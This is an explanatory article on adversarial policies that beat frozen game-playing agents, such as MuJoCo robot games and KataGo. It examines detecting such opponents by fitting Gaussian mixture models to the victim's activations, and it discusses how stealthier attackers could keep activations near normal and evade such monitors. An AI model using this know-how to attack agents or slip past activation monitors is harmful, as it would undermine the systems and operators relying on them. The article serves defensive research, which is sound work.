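# Detecting adversarial opponents from a game-playing agent's internal activations

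## Opponents that win by confusing a trained agent

An adversarial policy is a game-playing strategy that an attacker trains to beat one particular agent, the victim. The policy need not be good at the game. Some of the best-known examples lose to amateurs or lie on the floor, and they win because the victim blunders in response to what it sees them do. One possible protection is to monitor the victim's neural network during play and raise an alarm when its activations look unlike those that ordinary opponents produce. The observation behind this idea dates from 2019, and few researchers have tested it directly since.

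### Policies, self-play and zero-sum games

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the systems discussed here, a neural network called the policy network computes this rule. The network takes in numbers describing what the agent observes, passes them through layers of simple units, and outputs an action. Its activations are the numbers that the units output at one timestep.

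In a two-player zero-sum game, the victim's reward is always the negative of the opponent's. Exploitable agents ought to be hard to find in these games. Czempin and Gleave (2022) note in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that agents in games with shared interests may learn to cooperate in ways an opponent can abuse, while a zero-sum game gives them no reason to cooperate.

The usual training method is self-play, in which the agent practises against copies of itself. Ideally this ends in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither player can do better by changing its own. In a zero-sum game, an adversarial policy could not exploit a victim that played its half of the equilibrium. But self-play often fails to reach a Nash equilibrium. It can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, or settle into a local equilibrium that works against opponents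 similar to those in training but fails against a very different one.

### The robot games

Much of the evidence on detection comes from games introduced in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017). Two simulated robots compete in a three-dimensional world with realistic physics. The robots are either humanoids with 17 motorised joints or four-legged "ants" with eight. Each agent observes the state of its own body, the position of its opponent's joints, and a few facts about the game, such as where the ball is. Four of the games are relevant here, under the winning rules that later attack experiments used.

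| Game | Players | How a player wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | Humanoid kicker and goalkeeper | The kicker wins by getting the ball between the posts; otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it stays near the goal |
| You Shall Not Pass | Humanoid runner and blocker | The runner wins by reaching the finish line; otherwise the blocker wins |
| Sumo Humans | Two humanoids | A player wins by staying upright after the other has fallen |
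| Sumo Ants | Two ants | As in Sumo Humans |

Bansal and colleagues trained each agent against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, because training against only the newest version let one side pull ahead early and stay ahead. They still saw agents overfit to particular opponents. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Competitive Self Play*, such agents failed against new opponents with different characteristics, and the remedy was to vary the opponents during training. OpenAI released the trained agents, which later researchers call the "zoo". In these games, a "normal opponent" is a zoo agent playing the opposing role.

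Under the original rewards in You Shall Not Pass, a blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was still standing at the end and nothing if it had fallen over. Blockers therefore had good reason to stay upright, and the runners that trained against them probably met few opponents that lay down on purpose.

### How a fixed victim helps the attacker

Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents mostly added small disturbances to what the agent observed, which assumes that the attacker has access to the agent's sensors. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) uses a more realistic threat model, in which the attacker controls only the other player. The attacker can play against the victim as often as it likes and see the victim's actions, but it has no access to the victim's weights or activations. The victim's weights stay fixed, as is common in safety-critical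 systems, where engineers freeze a validated model so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

Freezing the victim makes the attacker's job much simpler. In the full game, the next state depends on the current state $s$, the adversary's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's action $a_\nu$, through a transition function $T$. If both players were learning, each would face a moving target. But a frozen victim draws its action from a policy $\pi_\nu$ that never changes, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment:

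$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

The adversary's reward function incorporates the victim's action in the same way. The adversary can now treat the victim as part of the environment, with regular behaviour that it can learn by experience. This leaves an ordinary single-player problem of finding the policy that collects the most reward over a game. Gleave and colleagues solved it with Proximal Policy Optimization, the standard algorithm that had also trained the victims. They gave a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

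The attack took little compute. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, under 3% of the 680 to 1,360 million timesteps used to train the victims. A run took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up or touches the runner. The runner falls over anyway, despite having a nearly clear path to the line. This adversary won 86% of its games, while the normal zoo blocker, which tries to block, won 47%. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper also won from the ground.

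Sumo was harder for the attacker because a player that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best zoo opponents did. The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues attributed this to dimensionality, since a humanoid victim observes 24 numbers describing the adversary's joints and an ant observes only 15. But the two games also differ in the players' bodies, and Bansal and colleagues had already noted that an ant moving at random is still a decent sumo opponent, while a random humanoid cannot stay upright. Czempin and Gleave later found adversarial policies in two much simpler games, although in one of them the attack worked only after they added a communication channel that gave the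 victim more to observe.

Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat most victims. Gleave and colleagues tested the victims against an opponent that moved at random and another that did not move at all. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, but as many as 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, so the evidence is weaker there. To beat most victims, an adversary had to behave strangely in a way that training had tuned to that victim. The victim also had to see the adversary, since victims that could not see its position mostly beat it. A detector that responds to strange behaviour may therefore flag opponents that pose no threat.

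### Why retraining has not settled the matter

The obvious response to an adversarial policy is to train the victim against it. Gleave and colleagues tried this in the game You Shall Not Pass, and it cut the original adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. However, a victim trained only against the adversary lost its skill against normal opponents. A victim trained against the adversary in some games and a normal opponent in others kept most of that skill, though the normal opponent's win rate still rose from just under half to 57%.

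Then they repeated the attack on the retrained victims, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first had and also beat the original victim. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, saw some progress because the new adversary had to trip the runner up, whereas the old one had won without contact. That is a fair point, but the change is of limited use to an operator whose agent still loses most of its games.

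In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) describe the problem as overfitting. A victim retrained against one attacker learns that attacker's habits, and may even get worse against others. More elaborate training does better. Czempin and Gleave trained agents against whole populations of opponents, which raised the amount of training an attacker needed in a simple laser-tag game, though the computing required grows with the population. Liu and colleagues let victim and attacker learn together at different speeds, which made victims less exploitable in a simulated sumo contest. In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) also reported better robustness than earlier training methods in two-player games. However, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PATROL as effective for one victim facing one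 adversary when the defender already knows about the attacker's agent. Simple retraining did not defend well against that paper's own attack in a setting with more than two agents.

Agents much more skilled than these robots can also be confused into losing. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the best human level, yet it loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, and KataGo fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured.

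Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) then tested three ways to fix this vulnerability in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But a new adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games. It used a different trick, which led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and its training took 6% as much computation as KataGo's. Another adversary, which used a larger ring, beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

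For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds. An adversary trained from an early checkpoint, with less than 5% of the final victim's computation, still won 81% of games when the victim searched 512 positions per move. Its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 positions, so the defence helped somewhat, but the ninth adversary in the series won 42% even at 65,536. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The new program lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

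In the longer version of the study, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources compared with finding it. New attacks remain a problem. Detection could help with these, at least in principle, because a model of how the victim's network behaves against normal opponents requires no examples of adversaries, so it might detect one that nobody has seen before. The Go results are a reason to try detection, but they are not evidence that it works, because the experiments only tested ways of making the victim harder to beat.

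### The detection problem

Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2023), in *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours*, ask whether a victim can tell from its observations, or from its own activations, that its opponent is adversarial. In the activation version, a detector receives the activations that the victim's network has produced so far in a game and must decide whether to raise an alarm, preferably while the victim can still respond.

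Liu and colleagues observe that a still image is enough to identify the 2019 adversaries, but an attacker can be subtler. In their version of the attack, the attacker controls the opponent at each timestep only with probability $\epsilon$, and the rest of the time the opponent plays its usual benign policy. They prove that the distribution of game states then differs from the normal one by at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. This bound is loose, because the measure of difference can never exceed 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is informative only if the attacker has control for about one step in a hundred or less. In their sumo experiments, they found much stealthier adversaries that won as often as the conspicuous kind, which is more worrying for a defender. If a victim has no memory,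 its activations at a timestep depend only on what it observes at that timestep, so an adversary that keeps the game states close to normal also keeps the individual activations close to normal.

The threat model also makes the defender's task easier by assuming that the attacker cannot see the activations. Nothing in these games implies that restriction. The weights of the zoo agents and KataGo are public, and anyone who downloads a network can read its activations.

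A detector can go wrong in two ways. It can miss an adversarial opponent, or it can raise a false alarm over a benign one. Two rates keep track of these errors:

- The **detection rate** is the share of adversarial opponents that raise an alarm. Misses make up the remainder.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of benign opponents that raise an alarm.

Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, since a detector that always sounds the alarm scores 100% on both. Caulfield Curley and colleagues consider false alarms worse than misses in their setting, because their victim responds to an alarm by ignoring its opponent's movements, which is a handicap against a normal goalkeeper. After a miss, the victim is no worse off than it would have been without a detector.

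The false alarm rate also depends heavily on which opponents count as benign. These should include both normal opponents, like those the victim met in training, and unfamiliar ones whose play is new to the victim but has not been optimised to exploit it. Testing only on normal opponents can make a detector seem far better at distinguishing adversarial opponents from benign ones than it is.

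## Modelling a victim's normal activations

A detector that has no examples of adversaries has to work from normal games alone. Gleave and colleagues showed one way to do this in 2019. They wanted to explain why their attack worked, and they did not turn the method into an alarm. Talk slides by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues list detection by density modelling among the defences left for future work. The procedure has four steps:

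1. Play the frozen victim against a normal opponent for many games.
2. At each timestep, record the activations of the victim's policy network as one list of numbers, $x$.
3. Fit a density model to the recorded lists. A density model is a formula whose value is high where the normal data crowd together and low where they are sparse.
4. Play the victim against some other opponent, record its activations in the same way, and compute the logarithm of the model's density at each new $x$. This is the log-likelihood of that timestep. The lower it is, the more unusual the activations.

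Which opponents score as unusual depends heavily on the games used to fit the model. Gleave and colleagues fitted each model to games against a single zoo opponent and held back some of that data for checking. The victims had met a wider range of play in training than that data contains, so an opponent can be familiar to the victim and still score as unusual. Anyone building a working detector would probably want to pool games against several normal opponents, but the zoo has only one for You Shall Not Pass.

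### The recorded numbers

The victim in You Shall Not Pass has a feed-forward network, which passes numbers in one direction from observation to action and keeps nothing for the next timestep. The victims in Kick and Defend and both sumo games have recurrent networks with a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which keeps an internal state from one timestep to the next. For every victim, Gleave and colleagues recorded activations only from the feed-forward layers. They describe joining two lists of 64 activations into one list of 128.

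Sources differ slightly on the details. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Gleave thought the team had used every layer but was not certain, because someone else had run the experiment. The paper's appendix is more reliable. Bansal and colleagues describe layers of 128 units, with two in a feed-forward network and one before the LSTM in a recurrent network. By that description, a recurrent victim would also yield 128 numbers, but a feed-forward victim would yield 256. The calculations below use the 128 that Gleave and colleagues report.

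In the released network code, *policy.py*, the network rescales each entry of an observation using a stored mean and standard deviation, and limits the result to within five standard deviations of the mean. Each hidden unit in the feed-forward victim then takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the tanh function, which maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1. In the recurrent victims, the layer before the LSTM instead replaces negative sums with zero.

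A victim's activations may not follow a Gaussian distribution. Tanh units can have many outputs near -1 or 1, and ReLU units may output exactly zero much of the time. The activations may also form separate clusters for different behaviours, such as running, turning and falling.

### The Gaussian mixture model

Histograms, the most direct way to estimate a density, are infeasible in 128 dimensions. Splitting each axis into just two bins gives $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, cells, nearly all empty. *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussian Mixtures* (Ashtiani, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) notes that the amount of data a histogram needs grows exponentially with the dimension, even if the true distribution is a single bell curve.

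A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) needs far less data because it assumes a shape. It is a weighted sum of $K$ bell-shaped distributions, its components:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \mathcal{N}(x; \mu_k, \Sigma_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

Each component is a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, with $d = 128$ here:

$$\mathcal{N}(x; \mu, \Sigma) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right).$$

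The weight $w_k$ is the share of the data that component $k$ accounts for, and the mean $\mu_k$ is the component's centre. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ describes how widely each activation varies around the centre and how the activations vary together. The product in the exponent is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the squared distance from the centre scaled by that variation.

A covariance matrix can be full or diagonal. A diagonal matrix records only how much each unit varies by itself, so within a component it treats the units as unrelated. A full matrix also records how each pair of units varies together. The difference could matter a great deal for tanh units. A tanh unit's output stays between −1 and 1 however extreme its input, and it may often be near one of those limits in normal play. Each unit's value might then look ordinary on its own even though normal games never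 produce the combination.

If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the grouping can be simpler. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) fits one Gaussian per action to the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. The robots set continuous forces at their joints, so there are no discrete actions to group by, and the groups have to be inferred by fitting a mixture.

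### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a victim had a single unit whose output in normal play was usually near 0 or near 4. A suitable mixture would have two equally weighted components, centred at 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares its log-density at three points with that of a single Gaussian with the same overall mean (2) and variance (5).

| Activation | Log-density under the mixture | Log-density under one Gaussian |
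|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.6 | −2.1 |
| 2 | −2.9 | −1.7 |
| 10 | −19.6 | −8.1 |

Under the single Gaussian, 2 is the most typical value, although normal play seldom produces it. An adversary that held the unit at 2 would get the best possible score. The mixture's density dips at 2, to about a quarter of its value at 0. The single Gaussian also has to be wide to cover both clusters, so 10 is much less extreme under it than under the mixture.

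The mixture's score at 2 is still not alarming, because 2 is only two standard deviations from either centre. A single unit gives weak evidence. But log-densities add across independent units, so if 128 units like this one were all at 2 instead of 0, the total would be 167 lower. This is one reason log-likelihoods in 128 dimensions can differ by much more than those in the table do.

A log-likelihood can also be positive, unlike the logarithm of a probability, because here it is the logarithm of a density. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it can be arbitrarily large if the data occupy a small enough volume. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a peak density of about 4, whose logarithm is 1.4. With 128 independent units of that kind, the peak log-density is 177. Tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, could easily have standard deviations this small.

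A log-likelihood therefore depends on the scale of the values being modelled. If every value in the example were ten times smaller, with centres at 0 and 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, all the mixture's log-densities would rise by 2.3. The three scores would become 0.7, −0.6 and −17.3, but the gaps between them would stay the same. We can therefore compare two opponents under one victim's model, but comparing the raw scores of two victims, or of an activation model and an observation model, is not very informative.

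### Fitting by expectation-maximisation

The standard fitting method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between guessing which component each timestep came from and refitting each component's mean and covariance to those guesses. If the timesteps were already labelled by component, one could compute the mean and covariance of each group directly.

It begins with a rough set of components, often from a simpler clustering method. The expectation step then computes, for each timestep $x_i$, the probability that it came from component $k$:

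$$r_{ik} = \frac{w_k \, \mathcal{N}(x_i; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_{j} w_j \, \mathcal{N}(x_i; \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}.$$

In the one-dimensional example, a value of 2 belongs half to each component, while a value of 1 belongs 98% to the component centred at 0. The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractional memberships and refits each component to its share of the $n$ timesteps. With $N_k = \sum_i r_{ik}$,

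$$w_k = \frac{N_k}{n}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i r_{ik}\,x_i, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i r_{ik}\,(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^{\top}.$$

The algorithm then recomputes the memberships from the new components. Each round of the two steps improves the fit to the data or leaves it unchanged, and the rounds continue until the fit stops improving.

The *Gaussian mixture models* page in the documentation for scikit-learn, a Python library, describes two weaknesses of the fitting method. It reaches only a local optimum, so different starting points can give different models. It can also break down if a component has too few data points. In the extreme case, a component shrinks onto a single timestep, where its variance goes to zero and its density goes to infinity. This counts as a perfect fit but is useless for detection. A unit that outputs zero at every timestep in a component causes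 a similar problem, because its variance there is also zero. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the variances, but the constant then affects how anomalous any later change in that unit appears.

### Choosing the size of the model

Gleave and colleagues tried mixtures of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 components, each with full and with diagonal covariance. Adding components always allows a closer fit to the data already recorded, so they needed criteria that reward something else. They used two. One was the average log-likelihood of held-out data, which the fit had not used. The other was the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which charges a model for its parameters:

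$$\mathrm{BIC} = m \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L},$$

where $m$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of data points and $\hat{L}$ the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. Lower is better. Twenty components with full covariance did best on both criteria for most combinations of game and victim, and came second for the rest.

This is a large model, with 167,699 parameters. Each of the 20 components has 8,384, of which 128 are for the mean and $128 \times 129 / 2 = 8{,}256$ are for the full covariance matrix, which is symmetric. That makes 167,680, and the free weights add another 19. With diagonal covariance the total would be 5,139.

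Full covariance had a better BIC than the diagonal version for most victims, despite the large penalty for its extra parameters. If $n$ is the 20,000 timesteps that Gleave and colleagues recorded per opponent, full covariance had to raise the average log-likelihood by about 40 per timestep to overcome this penalty. The units' outputs must therefore be strongly related to one another, and a detector that checked each unit separately would miss much of the structure of normal activations.

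The number of components, 20, is less informative, and does not show that the victims have 20 kinds of behaviour. According to scikit-learn's documentation, BIC can be expected to find the true number of components only when there is plenty of data drawn independently from a real Gaussian mixture. Activations from a physics simulation do not meet these conditions.

### Whether 20,000 timesteps are enough

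The recording for one opponent has 20,000 timesteps of 128 numbers each, or 2.56 million numbers. That is about 15 per parameter, or slightly fewer if the held-out data came from the same recording. This ratio overstates how much independent data there is, because the robot's posture and most of the activations hardly change from one timestep to the next.

The number of games is a better guide to how much the data vary than the number of timesteps. Normal games of Kick and Defend averaged 184 timesteps in the recordings of Caulfield Curley and colleagues, so 20,000 timesteps are about 109 games, or between five and six for each of the 20 components. The effective number of data points is between 109 and 20,000, and probably far below 20,000.

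Ashtiani and colleagues proved how many independent samples it takes, in the worst case, to learn a mixture of $k$ Gaussians in $d$ dimensions to within an error $\varepsilon$. The error is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples grows as $kd^2/\varepsilon^2$ for full covariance and as $kd/\varepsilon^2$ for diagonal covariance. With 20 components and 128 dimensions, $kd^2$ is 327,680 and $kd$ is 2,560. Even if all 20,000 timesteps were independent, they would be far fewer than 327,680, and the theory would not guarantee the accuracy of the full-covariance model.

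This is a worst case, and real activations may be much easier to model. A detector also doesn't need an accurate density everywhere. If adversaries push the activations far from the normal data, a crude model will give those activations low scores. The shortage of data matters more when the activations differ only slightly from normal, or when the operator wants to know how rare a given score would be in normal play.

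A simple calculation shows roughly how much lower a fitted Gaussian would score new normal games than the games used to fit it. If a single Gaussian is fitted to $n$ independent points in 128 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance from its centre always averages 128 over those points. Over new points from the same distribution, it averages about 147 if $n$ is 1,000, the number of timesteps per component here. If correlation makes those 1,000 timesteps worth only 250 independent ones, the average rises to 268. The log-likelihood contains minus half the squared distance, so new normal games would score about 10 points lower than the fitted ones if all 1,000 timesteps were independent, and about 70 points lower if they were worth only 250.

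A fair test compares the adversary's scores with those of held-out normal games, not the games used to fit the model. Gleave and colleagues held out normal data, but how well this works depends on how the data are split. Holding out whole games gives a valid test. If the held-out set is a random sample of timesteps, nearly every one has a close neighbour from the same game in the fitting data, so the model looks better than it is. BIC does not correct for this, because it counts each timestep as independent evidence, which makes a complex model seem better supported than it is when the data are correlated.

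If the fitted points average a squared distance of 128, hardly any lie near the centre, even though the density is highest there. Real timesteps always differ from the average in some way, so activations exactly at a component's mean would be very strange. They would still have a higher likelihood than almost all normal play, so an alarm that responds only to low likelihood would miss them.

### Observations or activations

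Nothing in the method so far requires activations. The same steps would work on the victim's observations, and for a feed-forward victim there is a simple argument that observations are at least as good. Its activations are a fixed function $f$ of the current observation $o$. Any rule $D$ that raises an alarm from the activations is therefore also a rule for raising an alarm from the observation, namely $D(f(o))$. The best possible detector that reads observations must do at least as well as the best possible detector that reads activations. In the language of information theory, with $Z$ standing for the type of opponent and $I$ for the information that one quantity carries about another,

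$$I(Z; f(o)) \le I(Z; o).$$

The activations may well contain less information than the raw observation. The network clips observations at five standard deviations from the mean, so a joint reading six standard deviations away produces the same activations as one sixty away. A detector with access to the raw observation could tell the two readings apart.

But real detectors are imperfect models fitted to limited data, so their performance depends on the choice of input. One argument for using activations is that there are fewer of them. In Kick and Defend, Caulfield Curley and colleagues count 384 numbers in the observation and 128 activations. A 20-component Gaussian mixture with full covariance would need about 1.49 million parameters for the observations, nearly nine times as many as for the activations.

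This advantage shrinks if the designer knows which numbers to model. Most of the 384 numbers describe the victim's own body, and only 24 describe the opponent's joints. A 20-component model of those 24 numbers would have about 6,500 parameters, far fewer than the activation model. It would lose some context, since a pose that is normal next to the ball may be odd elsewhere. But it would be less sensitive to the victim's stumbling, which changes the victim's observations and activations whether or not an adversary caused it.

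A better argument for modelling activations instead of observations is that activations are more closely tied to the victim's actions. A density model of the observations responds to any unusual entry, even one that doesn't affect those actions, whereas the network's layers enlarge some differences and shrink others. If an opponent waves an arm and this has no effect on what the victim does, the observation may be very unusual while the activations stay close to normal, so the detector avoids a pointless alarm. Conversely, an opponent can influence a feed-forward victim's choice of action only by changing the activations in its last hidden layer, because the network computes the action from that layer.

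Gleave's best guess about how the attack works, from the interview with Filan, fits this argument. A kicker might learn to step one way or the other depending on how the goalkeeper holds its body. An adversary could exaggerate that cue until the kicker loses its balance responding to it. If so, the exaggeration ought to be visible in the kicker's activations. Gleave added that nobody understood the mechanism well.

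However, even an adversary that has to change the victim's activations might produce ones that are ordinary in themselves but wrong for the situation, such as those of a runner swerving around a blocker when no blocker is in the way. A model that scores each timestep separately could give these activations a normal score.

Caulfield Curley and colleagues' trained classifiers did about equally well on activations and observations, but they prefer activations because any agent with a neural network has them. A simulated robot receives exact measurements of its opponent's joints, but a self-driving car has no such measurements of a pedestrian. This is a good argument where the raw input is a camera image, which is much harder to model than a few hundred joint readings. They also hope that activation-based detectors will transfer between tasks. The procedure would transfer, but the fitted model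 probably would not, because two networks with the same layout can use their units for quite different things after separate training. Observations are more useful for explaining an alarm, since an engineer can understand an odd elbow movement more easily than an odd value in unit 99.

### Victims with memory

The state of an LSTM layer depends on the current input and the layer's previous state, and so indirectly on everything the victim has observed since the game began. It can therefore hold information about the opponent that the current observation lacks. For example, the victims observe the positions of their opponent's joints but not the joints' speeds, which a network with memory could work out from successive positions.

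A detector that reads the LSTM state could therefore do better than any detector that reads one observation at a time, but it could not beat the best detector that reads the whole sequence of observations, since the state is a function of that sequence. It is unclear how far back the victims' memory reaches in practice. Bansal and colleagues trained the network by passing error signals back through only ten timesteps, which gave it little direct training to retain information for longer.

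Gleave and colleagues did not use this possible advantage in their recordings. In *policy.py* the hidden feed-forward layers come before the LSTM, so their outputs depend only on the current observation, even in a recurrent victim. Recording the LSTM state as well would add two lists of 128 numbers, for a total of 384. The observation in Kick and Defend is also 384 numbers long, so activations would no longer be the smaller input.

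## What adversaries do to a victim's activations

For each game, Gleave and colleagues fitted their density model to the activations that one victim produced against one normal opponent. They then scored the same victim's activations in held-out matches against that opponent and in matches against other normal opponents, a player that moved at random, and the adversary trained to beat this victim.

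The victim's activations had the lowest log-likelihood against the adversary, and only a slightly higher one against the random player. Against other normal opponents, the log-likelihood was almost as high as in the held-out games, except in Sumo Humans, where it was as low as against the random player. Gleave and colleagues charted the averages with 95% confidence intervals, but in the text they give only this ordering.

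Gleave later described one part of the result differently in the interview with Filan, recalling that the random player's activations were "much more likely" than the adversary's. The paper's wording is safer to rely on, but the two descriptions may be compatible because the scores are logarithms. A gap of 10 looks small on a chart that spans hundreds of units, but it means one density is about 22,000 times the other. For a detector, this ratio matters less than how much the two sets of scores overlap.

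Gleave offered two explanations for the adversary's low scores. The attack might find a region of the game where the victim is badly confused, or it might drive some of the network's features far above their usual size. The second explanation fits the recurrent victims better than the victim in You Shall Not Pass, whose tanh units cannot go beyond −1 or 1. An adversary there can only push units towards those limits or into unusual combinations.

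There is less evidence that other normal opponents look normal than there is for the finding about adversaries. Gleave remembered the result holding in "the other two environments" but not in sumo. One of those two must be You Shall Not Pass, but the zoo contains only one blocker for it, so there was no second normal opponent to test. That would leave Kick and Defend as the only source of the result, with one victim and two extra goalkeepers.

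Sumo is symmetric, so any zoo agent can play either side, and the agent labelled Zoo1 was both the victim and the opponent used to fit the density model. The model therefore describes how the victim's network responds to a copy of itself. Gleave added that the sumo agents had quite different win rates against one another, which suggests that they fight in different styles. Either fact could explain why the other two agents scored so low. A threshold strict enough to flag the random player would also flag ordinary sumo opponents, a problem discussed in the next section.

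### From average scores to alarms

Gleave and colleagues reported no threshold, detection rate or false alarm rate. The two rates can't be calculated from average scores, because two groups can have clearly different averages even when their individual scores overlap almost completely.

Suppose log-likelihoods against a normal opponent and an adversary both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, and the adversary's average is 10 lower. With 20,000 independent timesteps per opponent, the 95% confidence interval around each average is ±0.7, so the chart would show two clearly separate averages. But a random timestep from the adversary's games would score below a random normal one only 56% of the time, and a threshold that flagged 5% of normal timesteps would flag about 7% of the adversary's.

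These numbers are invented, and the real gap may be far larger. They show that a confidence interval measures how precisely the experimenters know the average. It shrinks as they record more data, while the spread of the scores stays the same. The interval may also be too narrow, because neighbouring timesteps are so alike. If the timesteps came from about 109 games, as in Kick and Defend, and each game counted as one independent observation, each interval in this example would extend 9.4 either side of its average, and the two would overlap.

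A few extreme timesteps can also pull an average down, since a log-likelihood has no lower limit. If an adversary left the victim's activations normal for 90% of the game and lowered the log-likelihood by 1,000 at each timestep in the remaining 10%, the average would fall by 100. The resulting alarm could help the victim if those timesteps came during the adversary's first contortions, but not if they came after the victim had fallen.

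A victim's own stumbling also changes its activations, so some of the adversary's low score may reflect the victim's failure rather than predict it. The random player provides a partial check. It hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass, so the runner nearly always stayed up long enough to cross the line, but the runner's activations still scored almost as low as they did against the adversary. An opponent's strange posture can evidently lower the score even when the victim doesn't collapse. The zoo blocker also won nearly half of the normal games, so the density model's training data probably included some falling runners.

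Gleave and colleagues did not publish a plot of the score against the time left before the victim fell, or a comparison between the adversary's games and normal games that the victim lost. Either would settle how much warning there is.

The adversaries that Gleave's team trained may also have been unusually easy to spot. Each one started from a randomly initialised network and was rewarded only for winning, so nothing in its training favoured normal play. Gleave told Filan that the team had also tried starting from normal opponents, but that their win rates did not improve. This approach therefore did not produce a stronger opponent that still moved almost normally, so the team could not measure how one would affect the victim. Liu and colleagues later trained stealthier sumo adversaries, which shows that such opponents can exist. Their effect on a density model could be much smaller.

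### Drawing the activations in two dimensions

Gleave and colleagues also plotted the activations using t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. The method maps points from many dimensions onto two so that close neighbours stay close.

It first turns distances into probabilities. For timesteps with activations $x_i$ and $x_j$, it computes

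$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)},$$

which is large when $x_j$ is one of the points nearest to $x_i$. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that each point should have, and the algorithm widens or narrows $\sigma_i$ until the point has that many. It then averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and divides by the number of points, which gives one value $p_{ij}$ for each pair.

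On the page, where the points have positions $y_i$, a similar formula with longer tails gives

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}\left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}.$$

The algorithm moves the points to reduce $\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. This sum is high when true neighbours are placed far apart, but it rises very little when distant points are placed side by side. The map is therefore fairly reliable for seeing which points are neighbours, but unreliable for judging how far apart two clusters are. Cluster sizes are also unreliable, because $\sigma_i$ adapts to local density, so tight and loose clusters can take up similar areas.

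Gleave and colleagues published a map of a Kick and Defend victim's activations, using 5,000 timesteps each against an adversary, a random player and a normal goalkeeper. The three opponents occupied clearly separate areas. The adversary's points were the most scattered, and the normal goalkeeper's the least. Maps for the other victims, in all four games, also separated the adversary from a normal opponent.

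The algorithm separates the opponents without receiving their names, but there are two reasons to discount this separation somewhat. First, Gleave and colleagues tried eight perplexities between 5 and 1,000 and chose 250 because its maps looked clearest, with a moderate number of distinct clusters. Choosing by eye tends to favour tidy maps. Second, a timestep's nearest neighbours are usually the moments just before and after it in the same game, against the same opponent, so some separation would appear even if two opponents affected the victim identically. A perplexity of 250 reduces this problem because it exceeds the length of an average normal game, but 5,000 timesteps is still only about 27 normal games. Each map also included only one normal opponent, so it cannot show whether a second would have occupied its own area.

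The wide scatter of the adversary's points is even weaker evidence, because t-SNE does not preserve the relative sizes of clusters. The variance of the original 128 activations would measure the spread directly.

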